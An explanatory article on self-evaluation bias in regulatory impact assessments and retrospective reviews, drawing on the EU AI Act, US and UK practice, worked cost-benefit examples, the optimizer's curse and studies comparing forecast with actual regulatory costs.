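# When regulators grade their own AI rules: the evidence on self-evaluation bias and how to correct it

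## What it means for a regulator to assess its own rule

In November 2025 the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union, proposed loosening parts of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) put the likely savings at roughly €297 million to €433 million. The Commission's earlier *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) estimated that the law itself would cost €100 million to €500 million by 2025. The two ranges count different things, so neither can be used to check the other, but both came from the institution that drafted the law.

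*Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis* (Wiener and Bennear, 2019) describes how governments have built large programmes to forecast the effects of new rules, and how demand has since grown for studies of what the rules did once they took effect. In most cases, the body that wrote the rule does both the forecasting and the later study.

Regulators assess their own rules in two kinds of document. An impact assessment, usually called a regulatory impact analysis in the United States, is a regulator's published forecast of the costs and benefits of a proposed rule and its alternatives. A retrospective review is a study of a rule already in force, which the EU calls an evaluation and the UK a post-implementation review. In this field, "regulator" is a loose term that covers an American agency that issues rules under powers from Congress, a British ministry, and the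 European Commission, which proposes laws that the European Parliament and the Council (the body of national governments) then amend and adopt.

### From forecast to review

The European Commission's 2021 Better Regulation Guidelines, the handbook for its own staff, set out seven questions for an impact assessment to answer. The full *Impact Assessment* (2021) for the AI Act follows them closely enough to serve as a worked example.

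Staff first describe who suffers from the problem, how large it is, and what causes it. For AI, the Commission listed six problems, including risks to safety, violations of fundamental rights, and the prospect of member states passing conflicting laws. Staff must then show that the EU has the legal power to act and good reason to use it, and state what the law should achieve.

The regulator next sets the baseline, a forecast of what would happen without the rule. The guidelines call for a "dynamic" baseline, which changes as other policies and expected events unfold. The AI Act's baseline assumed that the EU would have no dedicated law on AI, but that revisions of older laws on machinery and product safety would go ahead. The Commission expected rights violations and safety risks to grow under these conditions. It also cited market forecasts of €32 billion to €66 billion for AI in the EU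 in 2025, but argued that these could prove too optimistic because a public backlash against unregulated AI might limit sales. Such judgments affect the assessment because a more pessimistic baseline makes any rule look more useful.

Staff compare options against the baseline. The Commission considered a voluntary label for trustworthy AI, separate rules for each sector, binding requirements for high-risk systems, those requirements plus voluntary codes of conduct for other AI, and binding requirements for all AI. The UK Government's *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for Artificial Intelligence Governance* modelled a central AI regulator and a set of changes to existing sector rules, each against a baseline of no further AI-specific regulation.

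Staff estimate each option's costs and benefits as differences from the baseline. The net benefit is the benefits minus the costs, expressed in money where analysts can price both. Costs tend to arrive early and benefits late, so analysts discount future sums to make them comparable with present ones. Often they cannot price everything. The summary of the AI Act assessment gives a euro figure for compliance costs but describes the benefits (safer products, legal certainty, public trust) only in words, so there is no monetary net benefit to test later. The guidelines allow this: benefits should be likely to outweigh costs whether or not anyone can quantify them.

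The assessment then normally names a preferred option, which here was the high-risk requirements plus voluntary codes. Politicians can choose a different one, and the guidelines describe the assessment as an aid to their decision.

The last step is a monitoring plan. The Commission proposed to track serious incidents, AI investment, the share of companies using AI, public trust, and the number of AI systems suppliers recall or withdraw from the market. It counted fewer recalls as a sign of better enforcement, which is debatable because recalls also fall when inspectors stop looking. The Commission promised a report evaluating the framework five years after the law begins to apply.

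Under the guidelines, staff reviewing a law describe what the EU expected from it and what has happened since. They then judge how far the law succeeded and why, what EU action added, and whether the law still meets a need. The guidelines advise waiting for at least three years of reasonably full data. The Commission is also supposed to "evaluate first", meaning that it should review an existing law before proposing to revise it.

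The difficult part of a review is estimating the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the rule. It is easily confused with the baseline, a forecast of the counterfactual made years earlier. Suppose a regulator expects 1,000 injuries a year without a safety rule and 600 with it. If each prevented injury is worth €1 million and compliance costs €300 million a year, the forecast net benefit is €100 million a year. Five years later, there are 500 injuries a year. Measured against the old baseline, the rule prevents 500 injuries a year, 100 more than forecast. But manufacturers might have improved their products anyway, reducing injuries to 700 without the rule. In that case, the rule prevents only 200 injuries, and its net benefit is minus €100 million a year.

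Nobody can observe the figure of 700. *Evaluating Regulatory Impact Analyses* (Harrington and Morgenstern, 2004) illustrates the problem with American cars. Electronic fuel injection spread from a few high-performance models to the whole industry in the 1980s, while carmakers were complying with the Clean Air Act of 1970. How much of its cost should be attributed to the Act depends on whether fuel-economy rules or competition would have spread the technology just as fast, and analysts were still arguing about that decades later.

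### Who writes, checks and publishes

In the United States, the agency that issues a rule also writes the analysis of it. President Reagan made this a formal requirement for major rules in 1981. Robinson's *Guidance Is Not Enough* traces the present duty to Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton issued in 1993. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, oversees the process and can send back an inadequate analysis. OMB's basic requirements are that the agency state the need for the rule, discuss alternatives, assess the costs and benefits of each, and explain its choice. Outsiders can criticize the analysis during the public comment period for the proposed rule.

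The Biden administration replaced the 2003 version of OMB's detailed guidance, Circular A-4, in 2023. OMB withdrew the replacement in February 2025, after the presidency changed hands, and restored the 2003 text, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. Reviews of existing rules also have a legal basis. Wiener and Ribeiro, in *Environmental Regulation Going Retro* (2016), list orders from Presidents Clinton and Obama and a statute that requires agencies to review, within ten years, rules with a significant economic impact on many small businesses and other small entities.

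In the EU, the Commission department responsible for a policy writes the assessment, with a steering group from other departments. Departments often pay contractors for supporting studies, but the figures that reach legislators may differ from the contractor's. Haataja and Bryson (2021), in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, found that the Commission took most of its financial figures from an outside study but left some of that study's cost categories out of its own assessment.

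The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, a quality-control body inside the European Commission, examines every impact assessment and a selection of evaluations. A department that receives a negative opinion must revise and resubmit an impact assessment, but can choose whether to resubmit an evaluation. After two negative opinions on an impact assessment, the proposal can still go ahead if the vice-president in charge of regulatory policy agrees. The Commission publishes the impact assessment and the Board's opinions once it has adopted the proposal.

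Some proposals skip the process. The European Commission did no impact assessment for the 2025 changes to the AI Act. It called them technical, saw no alternatives worth comparing, and relied mainly on its own internal analysis. In *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026), the Commission promised to assess more proposals and to send a wider range of them to the Board. It also kept the power to grant derogations (permission to skip a required step) in cases of extreme urgency. In those cases, it must publish a shorter staff analysis within three months of the proposal.

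A larger gap between the assessment and the law can arise after the proposal leaves the Commission, because the Parliament and the Council can rewrite it heavily. The Commission reports that the Parliament has stopped assessing the effects of its own amendments and that the Council never started. An EU impact assessment therefore forecasts the effects of a draft. For example, the AI Act as adopted contains obligations for general-purpose AI models, the kind that underlie chatbots, which were not in any of the five options the Commission assessed in 2021.

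British departments also write and publish their own assessments, and the Regulatory Policy Committee, an independent review board, checks the quality of many of them. The *UK AI Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023) includes a signed declaration that, given the available evidence, it presents a "reasonable view" of what the main options would cost and achieve. It also includes a commitment to review the policy within three years of implementation. The signatory is answerable for the estimate but belongs to the government whose policy the estimate supports.

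### Why the job falls to the regulator

There are good practical reasons for a regulator to assess its own rule. Wiener and Bennear observe that the agency behind a rule may have the most data and expertise on it, as well as the legal authority to change it if a review finds a problem. In the EU there is also a constitutional reason. The European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, points out that the Commission has, in principle, the exclusive right to propose laws. Only the body drafting a proposal is in a position to compare options before a text exists.

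The same position creates a conflict of interest. An agency that reviews its own rule has to divert staff from new work that Congress, the president or the public is demanding, and the review may show that the agency made a mistake. Wiener and Ribeiro find it understandable that agencies hesitate to cast doubt on their past analyses or to expose their policies to repeal. Forecasts face a different pressure. Harrington and Morgenstern report, from case studies of environmental rules, that many analyses began only after officials had settled on a preferred option. Analysts who start that late have a strong reason not to report bad news about the option.

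The EU guidelines call for independent evaluations. But the European Commission considers an evaluation independent if it is based on all relevant information, reports good and bad findings openly, and is free of pressure from third parties. This definition does not cover pressure from the department's own leadership.

A conflict of interest is a reason to check an estimate, but it doesn't prove the estimate wrong. Giving the work to someone else introduces other interests. According to Harrington and Morgenstern, most outside critiques of American analyses come from advocacy groups or research bodies that have a known point of view and want to change the final rule. Companies know their own compliance costs best, but they often keep the figures private and have an obvious motive to exaggerate them before a rule passes.

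### Four questions about an assessment

Arguments about self-assessment go wrong when people treat evidence of one failing as proof of another. Harrington and Morgenstern distinguish three tests of an analysis: its content, how its predictions compare with outcomes, and its function in the decision. It helps to split the second test into the size of the errors and their direction, which makes four questions in all.

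A reader can check whether an assessment is complete by going through the document with a checklist, though a complete assessment may still be badly wrong. The economist Robert Hahn and colleagues checked 48 American analyses from 1996 to 1999 this way. They found that 90 percent put a monetary value on costs, 50 percent did so for benefits, and 29 percent calculated net benefits. For EU assessments, the checklist itself is open to dispute because departments have latitude in how they carry out the work. *Assessing the Quality of European Impact Assessments* (2024) describes the resulting confusion over what a good assessment looks like.

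To judge whether a regulator's forecast of a rule's effects was accurate, researchers have to wait for the outcome and estimate what would have happened without the rule. They also have to decide how close is close enough. Studies that Wiener and Ribeiro cite count a forecast as accurate if it falls within 25 percent of the later estimate.

A regulator's cost forecasts can be poor without leaning consistently towards or against regulation, as when half of them are double the true figure and the other half are 50 percent of it. A lean appears only across many rules, and it can depend on which quantity is being forecast. In the cases that Harrington and Morgenstern collected, regulators tended to overestimate total costs. They also overestimated the reductions in pollution or risk, mostly because the rules were not fully implemented, and their estimates of the cost per unit of reduction showed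 no overall lean. Someone who looked only at total costs would have concluded that regulators exaggerate the burden of their own rules.

An analysis can also be judged by whether it changed the decision. Even an excellent forecast may have no influence if it arrives too late or the law bars officials from using it. For example, the Clean Air Act forbids the US Environmental Protection Agency to consider costs when it sets national air-quality standards, but the agency still prepares cost-benefit analyses of those standards. To measure an analysis's influence, a researcher must also estimate what rule officials would have written without it.

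### Auditing a regulator and auditing an AI company

In AI policy, "audit" usually means checking whether a company's AI system meets the requirements that apply to it. Either an auditor or the company itself does the checking. Under the European Commission's 2021 plan, developers of many high-risk systems would do this check themselves, while systems that identify people remotely by face or other bodily traits in public places would need an outside assessor. National authorities would then police the market.

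Auditing a regulator means studying its requirements and its claims about them. An auditor checks whether the rule reduced harm compared with what would have happened without it, whether it cost what the regulator predicted, and whether the regulator reported the results fairly. Even perfect compliance would not establish any of this, because every company could pass its audit under a rule that prevents no harm. A rule that many companies break could also still do more good than it costs.

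The two kinds of audit share data. The Commission planned to judge the AI Act partly by the number of serious incidents, which it would learn from reports that AI companies must file with national authorities. If companies under-report, the count will fall and the law will appear to be working.

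## How bias enters an impact assessment

Suppose a regulator is considering a rule on AI software that screens job applicants. Every company using such software would have to pay an outside tester to check it each year, and then fix any faults that make it reject qualified people. About 10,000 companies use the software and a test costs €4,000, so the rule would cost €40 million a year. The regulator believes that the software wrongly rejects 20,000 people a year, that each of them loses €5,000 in earnings, and that testing would prevent half of these errors. On these estimates, the benefit is €50 million a year and the net benefit is €10 million.

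The rule is invented, but the situation is ordinary. An analyst could defend different values for almost every number in it.

### Choices that tilt the result

The regulator first chooses how to describe the problem. If its stated aim is to have all hiring software tested, only testing can achieve it. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the UK finance ministry's handbook for appraising policies, keeps an option off the shortlist unless it meets the proposal's objectives. Giving rejected applicants the right to have a person look at their case might help the same people for less money, but this option would be ruled out before anyone had costed it properly.

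The order of the work also favours some options. Under the British method, officials rate possible scopes for a policy green, amber or red, then carry the green one into the choice of solution. They continue in the same way through delivery, timing and funding. The shortlist then consists of business as usual, a minimum option, the preferred combination, and a more and a less ambitious version of that combination. Officials therefore have a preferred option before detailed costing starts, and two of the four alternatives are variants of it. HM Treasury requires a written reason for each rating, so an outsider can at least find where an option was dropped.

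Bias can also enter through the baseline. Software makers may be fixing these faults anyway. If wrongful rejections would fall to 16,000 without the rule, testing prevents 8,000 of them instead of 10,000, and the net benefit is zero. Seong and Mendeloff (2004) found a doubtful baseline at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety agency. Sam Batkins describes their study in an article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. For a rule on electrical work, the agency started from 235 deaths a year and expected to prevent 41 percent of them, or 97. When the researchers tried to reconstruct the baseline, they got 135 deaths, which would lower the number prevented to about 55. They found that the agency often doubled the public figures to allow for under-reporting. Some correction may well have been right, but they saw little evidence for one that large.

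The regulator must also make an assumption about how fully companies will comply. If every company buys the test but a quarter of them ignore the results, the rule prevents 6,000 wrongful rejections at the same cost and loses €10 million a year. Harrington and Morgenstern found that assumptions about compliance were a weak point in their cases too. People can also respond in ways the analyst did not consider. Some small companies might drop the software and go back to reading applications by hand, which leaves decisions open to their managers' prejudices.

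Finally, the analyst chooses which effects to value in money. People the software wrongly rejects may suffer distress as well as lose earnings. The analyst can describe that distress in words or put a figure on it, and a figure of €2,000 per person would make the rule worth having again.

| Assumptions, each added to those above it | Benefit (€m a year) | Cost (€m a year) | Net benefit (€m a year) |
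|---|---|---|---|
| As first estimated | 50 | 40 | +10 |
| Software improves without the rule | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| A quarter of companies ignore the test results | 30 | 40 | −10 |
| Analyst prices distress at €2,000 a person | 42 | 40 | +2 |

HM Treasury tells officials to price effects where they can, count those they can't price, and describe the rest. But its *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) notes that summary measures such as net benefit can't include anything without a price. Pricing applicants' distress instead of describing it therefore changes the headline figure, even with no new evidence about applicants.

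Assumptions deep inside a model can matter just as much. *Inflated Benefits in Agencies' Economic Analysis*, published by the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research institute, gives the example of fine particles in air. Until 2009, the US Environmental Protection Agency assumed that the risk of death tapered off below the lowest level at which there was evidence of harm. It then assumed that no level is safe, and most of the deaths its rules were supposed to prevent came from reductions below the old cut-off. The Mercatus Center considers the change poorly supported. Even if the agency was right, the estimated benefits of several large rules depended on one assumption, and readers can't tell that from a single figure for deaths prevented.

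A standard check for fragile results is the switching value, the point at which a changed assumption makes an option no longer worth its cost. For the hiring rule as first estimated, the switching value for the price of a test is €5,000, which is 25 percent above the expected price. The check is useful, but it varies only one assumption at a time. In the table, a baseline 20 percent lower and a quarter of companies ignoring their results together turned a gain of €10 million into a loss of the same size, though neither assumption looks extreme.

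### Optimism and misrepresentation

If analysts made these choices at random, their errors would roughly cancel out across many rules. But there are several reasons to expect the errors to favor the rule being assessed. One is optimism bias, a sincere tendency to expect one's own project to do better than it will. Another is strategic misrepresentation, which means deliberately skewing an estimate to get a decision approved.

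Most of the evidence on both comes from public construction, where final costs are recorded. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, compared forecast and actual construction costs for 258 transport projects. Costs exceeded the forecast in 86 percent of them. The average overrun across the whole sample was 28 percent, with 45 percent for rail and 20 percent for roads. Forecasts had not improved in 70 years.

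Flyvbjerg and colleagues reached their explanation by elimination. They argued that honest technical errors should scatter around zero and shrink as methods improve, but the errors they found did neither. Optimism could explain the direction of the errors, but they found it hard to believe that a whole profession would stay optimistic for 70 years without learning. That left the incentives of people who wanted projects built. They also relied on interviews by the planning scholar Martin Wachs, in which American planners, engineers and economists said they had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. One planner had repeatedly lowered the cost estimates and raised the passenger forecasts of a project for a local politician. Still, the researchers did not call this final proof that lying was the main cause.

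The weakest step in the argument is ruling out optimism as a cause of forecasting errors. It assumes that experts reliably learn from their own and other people's mistakes, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo disputed. Interviews can't settle the matter, because even people willing to admit to lying can't report a bias they are unaware of. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) acknowledges that although forecasters do not name optimism as a main cause of their errors, this could be because it is unconscious.

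Kahneman and Flyvbjerg later agreed that both causes operate. In *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2021) proposes that optimism dominates when the stakes and the political pressure are low, and that misrepresentation matters more as the pressure rises, though optimism remains. On this account, a technical amendment to the hiring rule would mostly suffer from optimism. Misrepresentation would be a greater concern if a minister had promised the rule in an election campaign.

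Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021), in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, extended the evidence to 2,062 public investments in 104 countries. They concluded that forecasts typically overstate the ratio of benefits to costs by 50 to 200 percent, depending on the type of project. Cost overruns were the larger problem, averaging from 24 percent for roads to 85 percent for dams. Benefits fell well short of forecasts for rail and bus systems but were fairly close for roads, bridges, buildings and power plants. Only 327 of the projects had data on both costs and benefits.

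These percentages should not be applied to regulation. Companies pay most of a rule's cost, so a regulator that underestimates it does not overspend a budget and may never discover the error. The direction of the error may also differ, since Harrington and Morgenstern found that regulators tended to overestimate total costs. Regulators can still use the method of checking a new forecast against the record of similar ones.

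The British government has built that method into its guidance. HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* on optimism bias lists percentages for officials to add to their estimates when they lack better data of their own. For capital costs, the range is 2 to 24 percent for standard buildings, 3 to 44 percent for standard civil engineering, and 10 to 200 percent for equipment and development projects. The upper figures reflect the average optimism found in past projects at an early planning stage. Every category is a type of project, so an official assessing the hiring rule would find no figure for regulations.

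### Cognitive bias among regulators

Research on regulators themselves is thinner and more theoretical. Cooper and Kovacic (2012), in *Behavioral economics*, built a model of an official with two concerns. The official wants to choose the policy that is best for society in the long run, but also wants to please a political overseer who controls budgets, promotions and public hearings. The overseer is assumed to prefer visible action that wins votes soon. The official's choice is a weighted average of the two policies:

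chosen policy = [θ × best policy + (1 − θ) × φ × overseer's policy] ÷ [θ + (1 − θ) × φ]

Here θ is the weight the official gives to society's long-run interest, and φ measures how strongly the overseer can reward or punish. Suppose the strictness of a hiring-software rule is scored from 0 to 100, the best rule is at 20, and the overseer wants 80. If θ is 0.5 and φ is 1, the official chooses 50.

Cognitive bias can also shift the official's choice. After a widely reported failure of hiring software, the official may overestimate how often such failures happen, because people judge an event to be common when they can easily recall an example. The official may also expect too much from testing. If these errors lead the official to believe that the best rule is at 40, the choice moves to 60, closer to the overseer's wishes, even though political pressure hasn't changed. An outsider couldn't tell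 this official from one who was more eager to please the overseer, and Cooper and Kovacic acknowledge that their model cannot separate the two effects.

They also admit the more basic limitation that their model assumes biases push officials towards short-term policies, which comes close to making the result true by definition. Their evidence for this assumption comes largely from experiments on people other than regulators, such as consumers and litigants.

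Their explanation of why such biases would last is more persuasive. A company that misjudges its market soon sees its profits fall. A regulator may wait years for a rule to get through the courts, and the rule's effects are hard to measure and seldom measured. By then, the official responsible has often left. Regulators therefore get much less feedback than builders do, which also weakens the argument, at least for regulators, that forecasters must be lying because honest ones would have learned.

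### The selection effect

Outcomes can fall short of estimates even if every analyst is honest and unbiased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that when people choose the option with the best estimate, they should expect it to turn out worse than estimated. An option can rank first because it is good or because its estimate is too high, and error usually contributes to the top ranking. This selection effect arises whenever governments adopt rules because their estimates look good.

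A worked example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the true net benefits of many candidate rules follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of €10 million. About two-thirds of the rules then lie between −€10 million and +€10 million. Analysts estimate each rule's net benefit with an independent error that has the same mean and standard deviation, so their estimates are as likely to be too low as too high. The government adopts every rule with a positive estimate.

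The estimates combine two sources of variation, so their standard deviation is √(10² + 10²), or about €14.1 million. They follow a bell curve centred on zero, so half of them are positive, and the positive half averages about 0.8 standard deviations, or €11.3 million. But only half of the variation in the estimates reflects real differences between rules, so a rule's true value is on average half its estimate. The average adopted rule therefore has an estimate of €11.3 million and a true value of about €5.6 million.

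The missing €5.6 million is estimation error that the government unknowingly selected for when it used the estimates to choose rules. The rejected rules have errors of the same average size in the opposite direction, but nobody discovers them because those rules never take effect. A quarter of the adopted rules do more harm than good, but using the estimates is still much better than adopting rules at random, which would yield an average net benefit of zero.

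*Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (Eliasson and Fosgerau, 2013) shows that honest errors in construction forecasts can average zero across all proposed projects without averaging zero across those that get built. Eliasson and Fosgerau took 461 road and rail schemes that had competed for places in a Swedish investment plan, treated the official figures as the truth, added random errors, and picked the 100 schemes that then looked best. The chosen schemes showed average cost overruns and benefit shortfalls of around 15 percent when the errors were about 30 percent, and around 30 percent when the errors were 50 percent. Average overruns in 21 earlier studies ranged from 0 to 50 percent, so selection alone could produce much of what researchers have found. Eliasson and Fosgerau say this refutes Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion, and they accept that there is substantial evidence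 of deliberate deception. Flyvbjerg and Bester also list selection as a possible source of bias in their own data.

Selection occurs only when estimates influence decisions. If a law requires a regulator to issue a particular rule whatever the analysis finds, there is little selection, so a consistent overstatement of net benefits would point towards optimism or misrepresentation instead. Selection can also happen early, when officials drop an idea after a rough calculation that they never publish.

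A stricter test for adoption raises the average true value of the adopted rules, but it also widens the gap between their estimated and true values. If the government in the example adopts only rules with estimates above €10 million, the average adopted rule has an estimate of €18.3 million and a true value of €9.2 million.

Smith and Winkler propose shrinking each estimate towards the average of similar options before using it. How much to shrink depends on how much of the variation in the estimates is real. In the example, half of it is, so analysts should halve every estimate. The estimate for the average adopted rule is then €5.6 million, which matches its true value.

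Halving the estimates corrects the forecast, but the government still adopts the same rules, including the harmful quarter, because every positive estimate stays positive. Shrinking changes decisions only when some estimates are more reliable than others, or when the average value of the candidate rules is not zero. For example, one rule might have an estimate of €20 million with a typical error of €20 million, and another an estimate of €12 million with a typical error of €5 million. The correct shrinkage reduces the first estimate to €4 million and the second to €9.6 million, so the second rule now ranks higher.

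Shrinking the estimates also does not remove a bias that they all share. Suppose optimistic analysts add €5 million to the estimate for every rule. The government then adopts more rules, with an average estimate of €13.3 million and an average true value of €4.2 million. Halving the estimates brings their average down to about €6.7 million, which is still €2.5 million too high.

The correct amount of shrinkage is also hard to know, because it depends on the spread of true values and the spread of errors, which a regulator can learn only from rules whose outcomes somebody has measured. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) warns that such corrections are sensitive to the analyst's initial assumptions about true values. *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* argues that they are often unrealistic where people understand the uncertainty poorly. This is likely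 to be the case for the first rules for a new technology.

### When the task is to justify repeal

The same mechanisms can also bias an assessment against regulation. Suppose the hiring rule has been in force for five years and a new government wants to abolish it. The benefit of repeal is the saved cost of testing, and the cost is the lost protection. Repeal would gain €10 million a year under the assumptions that made the rule lose that amount, but would lose €10 million a year under the regulator's original assumptions.

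An analyst can also overstate the case for repeal. One way is to assume that companies will go on testing voluntarily, so that applicants lose little protection, and still count the full €40 million as savings. Another is to include money that companies have already spent. If €1,500 of the €4,000 yearly cost is a share of equipment and training already bought, repeal saves only €25 million a year, less than the €30 million of protection lost even on the assumptions least favourable to the rule. HM Treasury tells officials to leave out such sunk costs.

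Psychological biases can also favour either intervention or inaction. Cooper and Kovacic argue that the first information an official receives is usually a call for action, which would favour intervention. But officials also interpret evidence to fit what they already believe, and one who thinks that markets correct themselves will demand more proof before accepting a rule. Attachment to the status quo protects old rules and obstructs new ones. In the model's formula, an overseer who wants deregulation pulls the official's choice towards a laxer policy just as one who wants action pulls it towards a stricter one.

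Selection also inflates the estimated gains from repeals. If all the candidate rules in the worked example were already in force, and the government repealed those with negative estimates, the average repeal would have an estimated gain of €11.3 million and an actual gain of €5.6 million.

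## How predicted costs and benefits compare with what happened

Studies comparing forecasts with outcomes find that regulators overestimate what their rules will achieve more often than they underestimate it, but also tend to overestimate what the rules will cost. The first error is what we would expect if optimism, misrepresentation and selection affect rules as they affect railways, but those same causes should lead regulators to underestimate costs. The errors are often large, and their direction depends on the agency and on what it was forecasting.

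### Counting hits and misses

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, set the pattern for later work. They searched the literature and consulted more than 50 experts to find rules that had both a regulator's cost forecast and a fairly detailed later study. They found 25 such rules, of which 18 came from US federal agencies, four from California, and one each from Canada, Norway and Singapore. They called a forecast accurate if the later estimate fell within the regulator's stated range of error or, where the regulator gave a single figure, within 25 percent of that figure.

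Regulators overestimated total cost for 12 rules, underestimated it for two and got it about right for five. The evidence on the other six was too thin to judge. Regulators also overestimated cost per unit of pollution or risk removed for 12 rules, but state and foreign regulators made half of those errors. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) overestimated cost per unit three times and underestimated it four times. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) overestimated it three times and underestimated it twice. (The paper's abstract gives six underestimates, which its results table shows are for cost per unit.) Harrington and colleagues concluded that the data for these two agencies did not support some critics' suspicion that agencies understate costs because they want to regulate.

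OMB's *2005 Report to Congress on the Costs and Benefits of Federal Regulations* applied the same 25 percent test to both the costs and benefits of 47 federal rules from 1975 to 1996. *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson 2011) counted 40 rules in that report with comparable cost figures. Agencies had overestimated the cost of 16, underestimated 12 and been roughly right about 12. Some errors were very large. For example, EPA's forecast of what a pesticide ban would cost grape growers was 20 times too high.

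*Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern, 2018) describes case studies in which researchers made more effort to estimate what would have happened without the rules. Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, commissioned nine of them. In one, the economist Randall Lutter examined a rule that required egg farmers to control a type of Salmonella found almost exclusively in eggs. For comparison, Lutter used illnesses from other types of Salmonella, which are common in poultry but not in eggs. If the rule worked, illnesses from the egg type should have fallen relative to the others after it took effect. Lutter could not detect any effect.

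The nine studies yielded 34 comparisons, 12 of costs and 22 of benefits or effectiveness. Morgenstern saw a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits.

| Study | What the regulator forecast | Too high | About right | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington and colleagues | Total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 |
| Harrington and colleagues | Cost per unit | 12 | 7 | 6 |
| Harrington and colleagues | Reduction in pollution or risk | 9 | 10 | 4 |
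| OMB, as counted by Simpson | Cost | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| Morgenstern | Cost | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Morgenstern | Benefits or effectiveness | 10 | 6 | 6 |

The ten cost overestimates in Morgenstern's tally come from only three case studies. One covered five energy-efficiency standards for household appliances, another the same water-treatment loan programme in four states, and the third protected wildlife habitat. Two other case studies found that costs had been higher than forecast, so counting by case study gives three overestimates and two underestimates. The appliance study also credited the standards with every improvement beyond the Energy Department's forecasts, including any that manufacturers would have made anyway.

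Results from Europe are similar, though the samples are small. Simpson summarises a British study of eight rules, in which officials overestimated the cost of five and underestimated two. In a study of five EU environmental directives, four of the cost forecasts were at least twice the later figure. Dutch forecasts were much more accurate. For eight regulations under a national environmental plan, officials predicted a total cost of just over €12 billion, 13 percent more than the eventual figure, and only one forecast was at least double the eventual figure. The researchers attributed this accuracy to good Dutch statistics.

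### Why costs and benefits go wrong together

Costs and benefits both depend on how much a rule changes. Suppose a regulator expects a rule to cut emissions by 10,000 tonnes a year. Removing a tonne costs €1,000 and prevents €1,500 of harm, so the regulator forecasts a cost of €10 million, a benefit of €15 million and a net benefit of €5 million. But by the time the rule takes effect, factories have already eliminated 4,000 of those tonnes for their own reasons. The rule therefore removes only 6,000 tonnes, at a cost of €6 million, with a benefit of €9 million and a net benefit of €3 million. The cost and benefit forecasts were both 67 percent too high, even though the regulator's figures per tonne were right.

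OMB lists OSHA's cost forecast for its 1978 rule on cotton dust in textile mills as five times too high and its benefit forecast as more than five times too high, so the ratio of benefits to costs was about right. OSHA had overstated the number of workers affected, and the industry then modernised to meet foreign competition, which also reduced dust. When the US car-safety regulator relaxed its bumper standard in 1982, it overestimated both the savings on each car and the extra damage by a factor of about two. The ratio stayed the same, but the net benefit per car was $8 instead of the predicted $15.

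A low total cost can therefore mean that society gets less from a rule, as Harrington and colleagues point out. OSHA's rule on coke ovens, which are used in steelmaking, had a much lower total cost than the agency predicted, mainly because many plants did not fully comply, even though the controls cost more per unit than expected. An agency can thus overestimate a rule's total cost because it underestimated how expensive compliance would be.

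Regulators can also predict costs accurately but benefits poorly. If the factories in the example spend the full €10 million on filters that remove only 6,000 tonnes, the cost forecast is correct, but the rule's costs exceed its benefits by €1 million a year. Similarly, in its programme for inspecting and repairing polluting cars, EPA slightly underestimated the cost of repairs but greatly overestimated how much they would reduce emissions, so a study that checked only the costs would have found only a small error.

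### Where the errors come from

Counts of overestimates and underestimates show the direction of errors but not their causes. In *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021) looked for causes in 28 peer-reviewed studies of 13 significant EPA rules. For nearly 70 percent of the rules, companies had complied in a substantially different way than EPA had expected. EPA had often relied on engineering models, which describe what equipment can do but not how a company chooses between options. It had also used inaccurate baselines and missed new technologies. Few of the studies estimated a rule's total cost, so they are better evidence of why forecasts fail than of whether forecasts tend to be too high or too low.

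Several of these causes affected the American acid rain programme, which let power plants trade permits to emit sulphur dioxide. Forecasters assumed that scrubbers, the devices that clean a plant's exhaust, would remove 80 to 85 percent of the sulphur dioxide. They typically removed about 95 percent, which made each ton cheaper to remove. Plant operators could also blend in far more low-sulphur coal than previously thought possible, and railway deregulation brought more of that coal to eastern plants. Deregulation and other outside changes would have cut emissions by some two million tons without the programme, so the programme itself had fewer tons to remove.

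People also adapt in simple ways. When American regulators were choosing a limit for the toxic chemical hexachlorobenzene in cattle, they worked from an estimate that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 animals. Farmers took steps to protect their herds and had to destroy three cows.

Regulators can also be too optimistic about technology. When EPA set quotas for renewable fuel, it expected advanced biofuels to develop faster than they did. In 2013, the price of the credits that fuel companies used to comply rose to as much as 1,400 percent above EPA's cost estimate. Credit prices are an upper bound on the cost and probably reflected some speculation, but typical prices were also well above the forecast.

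The way agencies make rules also causes errors, mostly by pushing cost forecasts up. Harrington and colleagues point out that companies protest when an agency's estimate is too low, but nobody has the same reason to protest when it is too high. Agencies also get much of their data from the companies they regulate. Simpson cites a study of 12 rules in which industry's own forecast was more than double the later cost for 11 of them. Agencies also sometimes soften a rule shortly before issuing it without updating the cost estimate.

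Some overestimates of cost are deliberate. Several American laws require an agency to show that companies can meet a standard with available technology. The agency bases its cost estimate on a technology it knows will work, but companies use that technology only if they find nothing cheaper. The EPA office that sets limits on industrial water pollution has routinely tried to estimate an upper bound, because a low estimate could embarrass the agency or weaken its case in court. Self-interest may not always lead regulators to understate costs, since a high estimate can make a rule more likely to survive, provided the benefits still look larger.

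### Why most forecasts can be too high without bias

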